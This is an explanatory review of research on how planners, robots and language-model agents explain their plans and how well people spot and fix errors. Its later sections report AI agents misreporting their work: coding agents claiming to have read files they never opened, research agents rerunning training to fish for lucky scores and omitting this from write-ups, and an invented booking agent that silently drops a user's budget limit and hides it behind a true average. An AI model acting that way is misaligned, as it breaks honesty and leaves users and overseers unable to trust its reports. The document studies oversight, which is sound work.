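Researchers at Ulm University, where the home-theater assistant was developed, also built a companion system that plans fitness training with its user. *To Plan for the User Is to Plan With the User*, by Behnke, Nielsen and colleagues, describes how the system decides what to ask. The designers list the decisions that matter to users, such as the day, the workout and the exercises, and the planner makes the rest. The system also considers the user's earlier choices, competence and current mental load.

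Sometimes the user's choices lead to a dead end, and the system has to undo them. In an experiment with 43 people, one group read only that the earlier options did not lead to a solution. The other group read that the gym was closed because of water damage and that they should choose exercises to do at home. The second group rated the system as significantly more reliable, understandable and technically competent. Two of the three test results imply 59 participants rather than 43, and the chapter does not explain the discrepancy.

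The more specific message also told people what to do next, so the reason alone may not explain the result. A closed gym is also unusually easy to explain. Behnke and colleagues note that planners often cannot identify which earlier decision caused a dead end, and then the system would have no specific reason to give.

Users of a prototype can also ask why a workout counts as strength training. An answer based on a task hierarchy would stop at the method that links the two, but the prototype also gives the definitions behind that method: front squats are an isotonic exercise, and isotonic exercises with a low or medium number of repetitions build strength. The full explanation for a workout with two exercises takes seven sentences, so it makes sense to give it only on request.

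### What users do not think to ask

A system that begins with a short answer cannot always rely on users to ask for the rest, because they need some idea of what is missing before they can ask about it. The receptionist can ask why the robot is at the charger, but if she has never thought about its battery, she will not ask whether one charge is enough for a second delivery in the afternoon.

The first answer also limits what the user can ask next. In the dialogues of Vasileiou and colleagues, after the opening question, users can query only statements that the system has already used as premises. If the robot first mentions the battery, the receptionist can ask about it, but not about a blocked corridor upstairs. *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (2021) fixes even the opening question, which is whether the plan can be a solution. Krarup and colleagues allow questions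 in any order, but acknowledge that the order can affect the user's conclusion. Their system also cannot detect whether a user who stops asking is convinced or has given up.

Menus and broad questions can help. The tool by Krarup and colleagues offers a list of question types, so users do not have to think up their own. The chat system for planning family activities accepted broad questions about all the remaining goals. But everyone in that study could see the full list of goals, so the study did not test whether broad questions uncover facts that users had never considered.

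Some people also ask few questions. In the study of the cleaning robot, 11 of the 48 people who could ask further questions stopped after one, although correct answers on the test earned a bonus. Those 11 averaged 1.18 correct answers, compared with 3.02 for those who continued. More motivated people may have asked more and answered more carefully, but the people who stopped early still missed most of the information. In the 2022 study of plan properties, some people never requested an explanation.

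A system could offer important facts before the user asks, but choosing them requires an estimate of what the user doesn't know. Vasileiou and colleagues mention a first attempt to estimate this from the user's arguments during a dialogue. Such estimates can draw only on beliefs that come up in the conversation. The receptionist revealed her mistake about the charge because the robot had mentioned the battery. If she had been wrong about the corridor, the conversation would not have shown it.

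## Which level of detail helps people predict and correct a planner

A system has to choose a level of detail whether it offers facts unprompted or waits for questions. User studies could guide this choice, but they measure different things. An explanation that people like or read quickly may not help them notice that a plan is wrong.

### What the studies measure

Suppose the parcel robot displays a message while it recharges. Researchers could test that message on receptionists in six ways.

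| Outcome | What the receptionist does |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rates the message |
| Workload | Rates how much effort the message took to understand |
| Task speed | Completes a task with the help of the message, against the clock |
| Prediction | Names the robot's next action, or what it would do with its battery at 70% |
| Spotting a bad plan | Decides whether to stop a robot that sometimes makes mistakes |
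| Repair | Changes the request or the plan so that the robot succeeds |

To show that an explanation helps people predict a planner, researchers have to collect predictions and compare them with what the planner does. If the explanation contains the answer, the test only measures reading. To show that an explanation helps people correct a planner, researchers have to test whether people can both spot bad plans and fix them, because someone can see that a plan is wrong without knowing how to fix it. The spotting test has to include good plans as well as bad ones, because someone who rejects every plan will catch all the bad ones but also reject plans that would have worked.

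Few of the studies described so far meet these conditions. The experiment with 28 Sokoban players measured speed and workload, and the studies of policy summaries mostly asked people which agent was better. Participants had to speed up a trip in the travel study with 180 people and find a better compromise in the studies of goal conflicts. These tasks are closer to repair, but neither required participants to recognize a faulty plan.

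Some recent work on reinforcement learning separates the outcomes more carefully. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) has separate hypotheses for satisfaction, trust, workload and whether people recognize why an agent failed. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants answered significantly more prediction questions correctly with the new explanations than with a simpler baseline. They also rated the new explanations higher, even though these were more complex.

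Measuring people's confidence is a poor substitute for any of these tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Participants readily noticed defects that made a check fail, but they often missed defects that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident. The researchers therefore distinguish between feeling attentive, behaving attentively and catching errors.

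### Cooking with an adviser that is sometimes wrong

Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, tested whether people can tell good advice from bad. Participants played a game in which they ran a restaurant kitchen and had to deliver several meals on time. A planner recommended each next action in one of three forms:

- Action only: chop the tomato.
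- Action with causal links: chop the tomato for the salad, the pasta or the veggie burger.
- Action with subgoal: chop the tomato for the salad.

The causal-link version, based on the method of Seegebarth and colleagues, lists everything the action could contribute to. The subgoal version names only the meal the action is for in the plan.

The study split 105 crowd workers into seven groups of 15. Three groups each received a different form of advice from a planner that was always right. Three others received the same forms from a planner that was right about 85% of the time, and the last group had no adviser. To create bad advice, Das and colleagues replaced the right action with one that a later meal needed, which avoided obvious mistakes such as throwing a steak on the floor. They warned participants that the adviser could be wrong and asked them to look for bad suggestions. After a tutorial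 and a practice game, everyone played two games with the adviser and a final game without it.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Following good advice | Similarly high with all three forms |
| Avoiding bad advice | Significantly better with subgoals than with either other form in one game, but not in the other |
| Delay of the meals, with the adviser | Significantly shorter with subgoals and correct advice than without an adviser, in both games |
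| Delay of the meals, after the adviser was gone | Shortest in the two groups that had seen subgoals, but significantly shorter only than in the group that had received faulty advice without explanations |

People who saw subgoals followed good advice about as often as the others, so they did not avoid bad advice simply by rejecting more advice overall. Length does not explain their advantage over the causal-link group either, since the causal-link text was often as long or longer. In a separate test, 20 people watched videos of the game and significantly preferred subgoals to the other two forms.

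However, the kind of mistake the adviser made may have favored subgoal explanations. The bad advice was always for the wrong meal, and a subgoal explanation names the meal. If the salad is due next and the adviser recommends moving the salmon for the teriyaki, the player can see the problem at once. The causal-link text could list several meals, which could make the same mistake harder to notice. Naming the subgoal would not have helped if the adviser had confused two steps within the salad, because both steps would have had the same subgoal.

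In the clearest comparison from the final game, people who had received faulty advice with subgoals did significantly better than people who had received equally faulty advice with actions only. Das and colleagues interpret the final game as evidence that subgoals train people better than causal links or bare recommendations do. The statistics don't fully support this, because the paper reports no significant advantage for the subgoal group over the causal-link groups or over people who had never had an adviser. Subgoals may have taught people the task, or faulty advice without reasons may have taught the actions-only group bad habits.

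### One cause or all its effects

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020), in *Are We On The Same Page?*, varied the level of detail in an explanation for a human-robot team. In their scenario, a robot guides a trapped person out of an office building damaged by an earthquake. Up to ten things may have changed since the person last walked through the building. A power outage, for example, activates a PIN pad at one door and disables the elevator. The robot can report the outage or each of its effects. It starts with the broader explanation and adds details until the person understands why its plan differs from the one the person expected.

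The study compared this method with two earlier ones that report individual changes. One presents the changes in a learned order, and the other, the online method of Zakershahrak and colleagues, spreads them over the plan's execution. The study recruited 68 crowd workers and used 54 responses.

| | Hierarchical | Spread over the plan | In a learned order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 94.4% | 86.6% | 77.5% |
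| Actions questioned, out of 36 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Average number of explanations | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama describe the 94.4% accuracy figure as the share of human responses that their algorithm matched, 51 of 54. This is evidence that the program learned which explanations people expect, but it doesn't measure how well people understood the robot. Participants also had to name the robot's next action after each explanation, which would be a good test of prediction, but the paper gives no separate score for it.

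The number of actions people questioned is closer to a measure of how well they spotted mistakes. The researchers had inserted random actions, and three of the 36 actions were truly questionable. People with hierarchical explanations questioned 3.2 on average, close to the right number, but an average is not enough to tell whether they questioned the right three. This group also reported the lowest mental demand. They received fewer than half as many explanations as the other groups, so the benefit could come from hearing less, hearing about causes instead of effects, or both.

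### Finding the cause of a failure and choosing a remedy

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested how people correct a robot that has stopped in the middle of a task. They showed people simulations of a robot that failed to move an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Participants had to identify the cause and choose a remedy. There were six possible causes, such as an object that was out of reach or hidden behind another.

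Everyone first judged six failures without help. They then judged 12 more with one of five kinds of explanation:

- nothing
- the failed action, such as not finding the object
- the failed action and the reason, such as the object being hidden from view
- the failed action and the last step that had worked
- the failed action, the reason and the last step that had worked

The study was about novices, so the researchers removed ten of the 80 participants for getting every answer right in the first part. They then measured how much each of the remaining 70 improved in F1, an accuracy score. Explanations with a reason improved participants' identification of causes significantly more than explanations with only actions (p = 0.014) or no explanation (p = 0.0012).

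The results for remedies were weaker. Explanations with a reason helped people choose a remedy significantly better than no explanation did (p = 0.007), as did those with the last successful step (p = 0.006), but Das and colleagues report no significant difference between the kinds of explanation. The study therefore doesn't show which level of detail helps most with remedies. The researchers recommend the fullest version for both purposes, but acknowledge that they let explanations be as long as necessary and did not examine the trade-off between detail and brevity.

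LeMasurier and colleagues used a physical robot of the same model, which had to put a screw into a container called a caddy. An experimenter caused three kinds of failure. 186 people each watched three videos, one for each kind of failure, and the robot gave a different level of explanation in each. The base message was that it could not complete its task. The reactive message, supplied by a behavior tree, included the failed subgoal and action, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw." The proactive message included a violated assumption, such as a part being within reach, and what the robot would therefore be unable to do.

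| Cause of the failure | Base: correct answers | Reactive: correct answers | Proactive: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The proactive message was significantly better than the other two for every failure. The reactive message was no better than the base message when someone had moved the bin, and it may have misled people when the bin was empty. In that case, 52% of those who heard it concluded that the robot could not detect screws that were in the bin, compared with 5% of those who heard the base message. An action-level explanation can be accurate and still lead a worker to check the camera when the robot needs more screws. People were also more confident in their answers with the reactive message than with the base message (5.7 versus 5.2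 on a seven-point scale).

Two other differences may have contributed to the proactive message's success. The robot gave this message as soon as it detected the problem, while the other messages came after the failure. The message also named the violated assumption, so participants could answer the multiple-choice question by recognizing what they had just heard. The study did not ask them to choose a remedy, but a worker who hears that the bin is empty would probably know what to do.

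### The same explanation in words and pictures

The way a system presents an explanation can also affect how well people understand it. *VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021) compared text with diagrams for model reconciliation. To be sure of what participants believed, the researchers taught them an incorrect planning model. Some learned that planes can fly between any two locations, although in the correct model they can fly only between hubs. Others learned the wrong starting place for a package.

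Participants first made a plan that worked in the incorrect model. They then received an explanation of the error, answered seven questions about it, and tried to correct their plan. One group read the explanation as text. The other also saw a map of the trucks, planes and packages, and a diagram that highlighted the failed preconditions. The analysis covers the 169 people who succeeded in making the first plan.

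| Result | With diagrams (86 people) | Text only (83 people) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 | 0.02 |
| People who corrected the plan | 69.8% | 62.7% | 0.41 |
| Average time to correct the plan | 203 seconds | 251 seconds | 0.48 |

The diagrams significantly improved comprehension, although both groups received the same kind of correction to their model. If an experiment compared a coarse diagram with detailed text, researchers could easily attribute such a difference to the level of detail rather than the medium. (The reported comprehension test gives a sample of 193 people rather than 169, so its p-value is less certain than it looks.) The medium also affects opinions. *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task* (Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld, 2024) tested four ways for a robot to communicate failures. The 24 participants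 considered speech more humanlike than visual and other non-verbal cues.

Better comprehension did not clearly lead to better plans. Eleven people answered at least six of the seven questions correctly but still failed to correct their plan. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to typing errors and conclude that the questions measure understanding more accurately than the plans do. Some of these people may instead have known the correct fact but been unable to form a new plan from it, which is the gap in planning capability that Krarup and colleagues describe. Either way, the plan is the more relevant result for someone who has to correct a planner.

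### When more detail does not help

Two experiments from 2026 varied the amount of detail directly, and both produced null or negative results. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared full explanations with shorter contrastive ones. In the paper's example, an agent gets its own staff card to make coffee in the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including the agent's goal, the absence of a colleague who has a coffee machine, and a preference for free coffee over the coffee shop. If the user asks why the agent did not borrow a colleague's card, only two parts remain: the agent's own card was available, and it prefers to use that one.

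In the user study, 104 people judged a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone in three situations each. They received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Those who received explanations rated the two kinds similarly for quality and level of detail in all six situations. When participants saw both kinds side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others. They still trusted both machines significantly more with contrastive explanations.

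In two of the six situations, people who received full explanations were less sure that the machine had done the right thing than people who received none. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce trust. The machines in the study always behaved correctly, so the added doubt was unwarranted. With a machine that sometimes fails, the same doubt might help people catch more errors, but the study could not test this.

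In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants checked answers, including wrong ones, from an AI agent that searches the web. In a first study, people found the agent's full record of its steps long and cumbersome, and missed small errors with large consequences. A second study tested three shorter displays with 12 people. They found errors least often with a flowchart of the agent's process, and most often with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had seemed reasonable.

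The researchers then built an interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with another 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The size of these effects is uncertain with so few participants, but measuring only speed and confidence would have made the new interface look like a clear success.

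### What the studies leave mixed together

Almost every comparison changes an explanation's length along with its level of detail. The full robot-failure explanations contained more words than the short ones, the hierarchical explanations contained fewer messages, and Winikoff's contrastive explanations were shorter by design. The restaurant game comes closest to separating the two, because its causal-link and subgoal texts were often similar in length. But the causal-link text could list several purposes, while the subgoal text named one.

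Most participants were crowd workers who had just learned about the system, so their results help answer questions about newcomers, but not about technicians or dispatchers with years of experience. No study here gave novices and experts the same levels of explanation and compared the results. Kumar and colleagues separately analyzed the 70 participants with a computer science background. In this small subgroup, 79% corrected their plan with diagrams and 59% with text alone, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.12).

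The tasks were also short, and mistakes had only minor consequences. In the restaurant game, people lost the adviser minutes after last using it, so the results cannot show what happens when someone loses a planner they have relied on for a year. Players might also ignore an explanation that a real chef would read, because serving a meal late in a game does little harm.

Finally, studies of plan explanation often use a planner that is always right. Participants then do best by accepting every plan, so an explanation that merely persuades them will look as good as one that informs them. Some studies that include errors insert random actions, which are probably easier to notice than plausible mistakes. The restaurant study used plausible mistakes, but they were all of one kind, and participants were warned to expect them.

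### An experiment that could separate level from length

A better experiment would vary level and length independently. For example, the parcel robot's message about recharging could be written at two levels, with a ten-word and a 25-word version of each.

| | About the task | About the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 words | The robot is recharging so it can fetch your parcel. | The robot is recharging because its battery is below 50%. |
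| 25 words | The robot is recharging so it can fetch your parcel, which it will pick up on the third floor and hand over at the desk. | The robot is recharging because its battery is at 41%, and it has to be above 50% to ride the lift to the third floor. |

A longer message always adds some information, but here the added information stays at the same level. All versions would be text in equally plain words and would appear at the same moment. A fifth group would receive no explanation. Half the participants would be office workers and half technicians who maintain such robots.

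The robot's plan would usually be right, but it would sometimes contain one of two errors. In a task error, the robot sets out to fetch the wrong person's parcel. In a fact error, it recharges because of a faulty reading, although the charger shows the battery at 80%. Messages about the task should reveal the first error, and messages about the facts should reveal the second. If each level helps only with its own kind of error, the advantage of subgoals in the restaurant game may have come from the errors chosen for that game. If one level helps with both, that level would be a better default.

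Participants would decide each time whether to let the robot continue, and the researchers would count the errors they missed and the good plans they stopped. Anyone who stopped the robot would then have to correct its request or its information, and the planner would run again to check whether the correction worked. To test prediction, the researchers would describe a new morning on which the battery is at 70% and ask what the robot will do first. The right answer is "ride up without recharging." People who read the messages about facts could work this out from the threshold given there, while people who know only that the robot recharges to fetch parcels might expect it to recharge again. A question about what the robot will do after picking up the parcel would favor the longer message about the task. The test should include both kinds of question so that it doesn't favor one level.

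Half the participants would receive no warning that the robot can be wrong. Everyone would return a week later and repeat the task without explanations, to test whether they had learned anything lasting.

Such an experiment would need far more people than most of these studies had. Suppose each person judged a single bad plan, and a better explanation raised the share who reject it from 60% to 75%. Researchers would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. The restaurant study had 15 per group, although each person judged many recommendations. Repeated judgments would reduce the number of people needed, as long as the analysis accounts for them coming from the same person.

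## Applying these methods to language-model agents

In the proposed experiment, researchers could check every message from the parcel robot against its planning model. Most agents built on language models have no planning model. Such an agent receives a request in ordinary language, writes a plan, and calls tools such as a search engine or a booking site. If the user asks why it took a step, the same language model writes the answer. The plan and the explanation are both generated text, so the explanation may give reasons that did not lead to the step.

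A reasoning trace, the text a model generates while working on a problem, is not a reliable record of the model's reasons either. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite evidence that an answer can be correct even when the trace does not reflect the computation behind the answer, or does not make sense. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries of the traces instead of the full text.

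Without a planning model, an agent also lacks the basis for other kinds of explanation. A planner that has searched every possibility can establish that no plan meets a request, but an agent that reports finding no way to do something may have missed one. A planner can also answer "why not do it this way?" by computing the best plan that includes the user's alternative. An agent can try again with the alternative included, but two attempts at the same task can differ by chance, so comparing them may not show what the alternative changed.

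### Three ways to connect an explanation to the work

Developers can recover some of these guarantees in three ways.

| Approach | What it can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A language model translates questions and answers for a symbolic planner, which has an explicit planning model | The planner's answer follows from its model | The language model misreads the question or misstates the answer, or the planning model is wrong |
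| The agent writes a task hierarchy before it acts | Each action belongs to a step that the user could read beforehand, if the system keeps to the plan | The plan does not work, or the agent carries out a step badly |
| A language model writes a summary from the action log afterwards | Users can trace each line to recorded actions, if the system provides links | The summary leaves out something important or gives a reason that the log does not contain |

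The chat interface to goal conflicts uses the first approach, and RONAR's narrations use the third. Translation keeps the most guarantees, but only for tasks that someone has already described in a planning model.

A plan hierarchy written by a language-model agent looks like the task hierarchies in HTN planning but supports weaker explanations. Its steps usually have no formal preconditions or effects, so a program cannot find the causal links between them. Seegebarth and colleagues use four rules to prove that a step is necessary. Only the two about breaking down tasks would apply here, and under them every step the agent wrote down is necessary.

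### A true summary that hides a broken limit

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) includes a task in which an agent plans a trip to Japan from October 1 to 7, with a visit to the deer park in Nara on October 4 and hotels costing no more than 10,000 yen a night. Suppose an agent receives a similar request and leaves this invented log.

| Entry | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book flights | Out on October 1, back on October 7 |
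| 2 | Book a hotel in Tokyo | 3 nights at 7,000 yen |
| 3 | Search for hotels in Kyoto up to 10,000 yen | None available |
| 4 | Search for hotels in Kyoto at any price | 14 available |
| 5 | Book a hotel in Kyoto | 2 nights at 12,500 yen |
| 6 | Book a hotel in Osaka | 1 night at 8,000 yen |
| 7 | Buy a train ticket to Nara | Valid on October 4 |

The agent then writes: "Your trip is booked. You fly out on October 1 and back on October 7, visit Nara on October 4, and stay in hotels that cost an average of 9,000 yen a night."

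Every statement in this summary is true. The six nights cost 54,000 yen, an average of 9,000 yen a night. But both nights in Kyoto cost 2,500 yen more than the user allowed, and a user who reads "9,000 yen" will probably assume the agent kept to the limit. The average leaves out the price of each night, just as the receptionist's model leaves out the battery.

Linking each line of the summary to the log would give the user a way to discover the problem.

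| Line of the summary | Linked entries | What the user would find |
|---|---|---|
| Flights on October 1 and 7 | 1 | The dates are correct |
| Visit to Nara on October 4 | 7 | The ticket is for the correct day |
| Hotels at an average of 9,000 yen | 2, 5, 6 | The nights in Kyoto cost 12,500 yen each |
| None | 3, 4 | The agent found no room within the limit, so it searched without the limit |

The links show the high price, and the two entries without a link show that it came about because the agent dropped the user's limit when it could have asked what to do. However, a real log may have thousands of entries, most of them trivial, and few users would read those the summary doesn't cover.

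A safer method would start from the request and link each of the user's constraints to the relevant log entries. A program could then compare 12,500 with 10,000 without relying on a language model's judgment. This works only for constraints that someone has listed. The log also cannot show whether another booking site had a cheaper room in Kyoto, because it contains only the agent's searches.

A symbolic planner with the same hotels and price limit in its model would report that no valid plan includes two nights in Kyoto. A written hierarchy would expose the problem only if its steps were specific enough. The booking conflicts with "book a hotel in Kyoto for up to 10,000 yen" but not with "book a hotel in Kyoto".

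Links also have to lead to what the tools recorded, not to the agent's description of it. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a web agent ordering food logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

### Finding the fact behind a user's question

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) applies the translation approach to a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments do everyday tasks. A language model uses the user's question to find one difference between the user's beliefs and the robot's model, whereas earlier methods of model reconciliation compare the robot's model with a model of the user. Someone who asks "Why can't you pour from the thermos into the green mug?" presumably believes that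 the robot knows both objects, has located them and is able to pour.

The robot has a database of familiar objects, a world model of the objects it has currently located, and an action model with preconditions. The program searches them in order:

1. If the object is not in the database, the robot explains that it does not know the object.
2. If the robot can already carry out the action, it tells the user so.
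3. If the object is not in the world model, the robot explains that it has not located it.
4. If a precondition is missing, the robot names it, for example that it must first be holding the thermos. If the action is neither available nor blocked by a precondition, the robot explains that it has not learned the action.

The language model matches the user's words to the robot's names for things, such as "greenish cup" to "green_mug", and puts the answer into a sentence. The reason comes from the robot's models. The explanation also lets the user correct the robot. If the robot explains that it cannot put something in the microwave because the door is closed, the user can reply that the door is open, and the program changes that fact in the world model. A mistaken user could introduce an error this way.

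If the robot has not located an object, the system can suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view. Besch and colleagues tested the explanations and these suggestions on 40 scenes, running each scene three times. They used Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small language model that can also interpret images.

| Task | Scenes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explain whether the robot has located an object | 13 | 100% |
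| Explain which precondition is missing | 11 | 79% |
| Suggest how to get a better view | 16 | 78% |

The same language model did considerably worse on all three tasks when it received the camera image and a general description of the robot but not the robot's models. Many of its errors about preconditions came from unusual names. The database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of such names raised accuracy from 79% to 92%. Besch and colleagues tested the dictionary on the same scenes where they had noticed the problem, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

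One of the researchers and the same language model judged whether the answers were correct, and the percentages are averages of their judgments. The two agreed closely, but neither was independent of the system. The researchers also operated the real robot themselves. Their results show that the system can usually find the relevant fact, but not whether the explanation helps a wheelchair user understand the problem or fix it.

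### Letting users edit an agent's plan

Gaole He and colleagues tested whether people can correct an agent that writes a hierarchical plan before it acts. Their agent, based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote numbered steps and substeps, then turned each main step into one action. The 248 participants supervised it on six simulated tasks, three of which began with a flawed plan. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

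Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. In all four groups, trust was calibrated 50% or 51% of the time on average, about what people would score by trusting every plan if half were flawed. On the three tasks that began with a flawed plan, no group scored above 27%. Being able to edit plans therefore did not make people better at judging them.

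The effect on errors depended on the task.

| Task | What went wrong | Success without the control | Success with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | The plan put both exchanges in one step, so the agent made only one | 0% | 10–13% (editing the plan) |
| Plan a trip to Japan | The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request | 3–6% | 22–23% (checking each action) |
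| Set and change alarms | The original plan had no errors | 89–95% | 75–82% (editing the plan) |

In the currency task, the agent planned at the wrong level of detail, grouping two actions under one step when the system could carry out only one action per step. Splitting the step would have fixed the error, but few participants managed to fix it, even though the tutorial covered this rule. In the alarm task, people who could edit the plan made a correct plan worse. Across all six tasks, neither control significantly improved the success rate, and both made the work more demanding in some respects.

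GPT-3.5 Turbo is far weaker than current models, which would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it is unclear whether people would notice the ones that remain. The study gave everyone plans in the same format, so it cannot show whether a coarser or finer hierarchy would have helped.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports more encouraging results from 16 people who used PISTA, a spreadsheet agent. PISTA divides its work into separate actions that users can inspect and change while it runs. According to the paper, participants caught errors they would have missed in a review afterwards.

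But checking every action takes effort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who approve an agent's steps have to judge each one as an expert would, remember what the agent has already done and anticipate the consequences. It adds that current interfaces are not designed to support this much work. A good summary could reduce the work, provided it does not hide the agent's errors.

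### Summaries of the process and summaries of the requirements

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three summaries: a flowchart, a checklist of requirements and assumptions, and a short text that linked its claims to screenshots. The summaries differed most in accuracy when the agent's answer was wrong.

| Summary | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time |
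|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart is closest to a task hierarchy, and an agent can take sensible steps and still use the wrong price in one of them. The checklist starts from what the user asked for, like the list of constraints in the booking example. However, each kind of summary was paired with different tasks, which could explain some of the difference. People using the checklist also took longer and consulted the full log more often, which may have helped them find errors.

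When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the later interface built around this checklist and 3.6 with the original display. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to this false confidence.

The researchers prepared those check marks by hand from the agent's own account, so if the log wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, they marked it as met. A booking agent that recorded its hotels as "within budget" would get a check mark for the price limit even if they cost more. To prevent this, a program would have to set the marks by comparing the actual prices with the limit.

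A passing check can also mislead people when it is accurate but incomplete. In the study of coding agents by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants corrected only 28 of 71 defects that had passed the automatic checks, although they had been told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They corrected 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task without defects came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a series of successful tasks can quickly make people less watchful.

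### How accurately agents describe their work

Even a careful reader can be misled if the agent's report is wrong. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 coding agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared the agents' final reports with records of their actions. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some of the files it was supposed to review unopened. In about four fifths of those runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything.

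Together, these figures mean that about half of all the reports did not disclose that the review was incomplete. Runs with such reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file. A program could detect the omission by comparing the list of files with the log, because the agent cannot have reviewed a file it never opened. The comparison would not show whether the agent properly examined the files it did open.

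Omissions are harder to detect when they concern the meaning of a result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether two agents could invent a better way to train a language model. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement from a method that human researchers developed, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

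Both agents repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its repetitions as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repetitions only briefly in its final write-up, and Sol did not mention them at all in its own. Both agents also described their methods in detail without making clear that these contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had built on.

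Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups left out essential information without being directly untrue, much as the summary of the trip to Japan did. Links to the logs would have led readers to the repeated runs, but readers would still have needed to know why repetition can inflate a score. A program can check whether a trip stays within the user's price limit, but a research report can mislead in ways that nobody has listed beforehand.

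### When generated explanations help

Some experiments have found that generated explanations help people make better judgments. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 people answered 12 questions about trust evaluation, the task of estimating how far one party can rely on another. Their accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25% when they had explanations from a language model. However, the explanations supported individual answers rather than a long series of actions.

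Palod and colleagues tested whether explanations help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They showed high school graduates difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged four right and four wrong answers. The last column below is derived from the paper's accuracy figures.

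| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The traces raised the acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only two, so they seemed to give people some useful information. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes traces and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative", because they led people to accept more answers. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group without explanations, at 47%, compared with 41% to 44% in the other groups.

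Only arguments for and against the answer clearly reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted, although with groups this small, a drop from 53% to 47% could be due to chance. Traces and their summaries seemed most helpful to participants who were familiar with a problem, while arguments for and against the answer were better for those who doubted they could solve it.

A booking agent could similarly be required to give the strongest objection to its own plan. For the trip to Japan, the strongest objection should be the price of the hotel in Kyoto. The language model might still choose a weaker one, such as the early flight, so the user would also need a separate check of the price limit.
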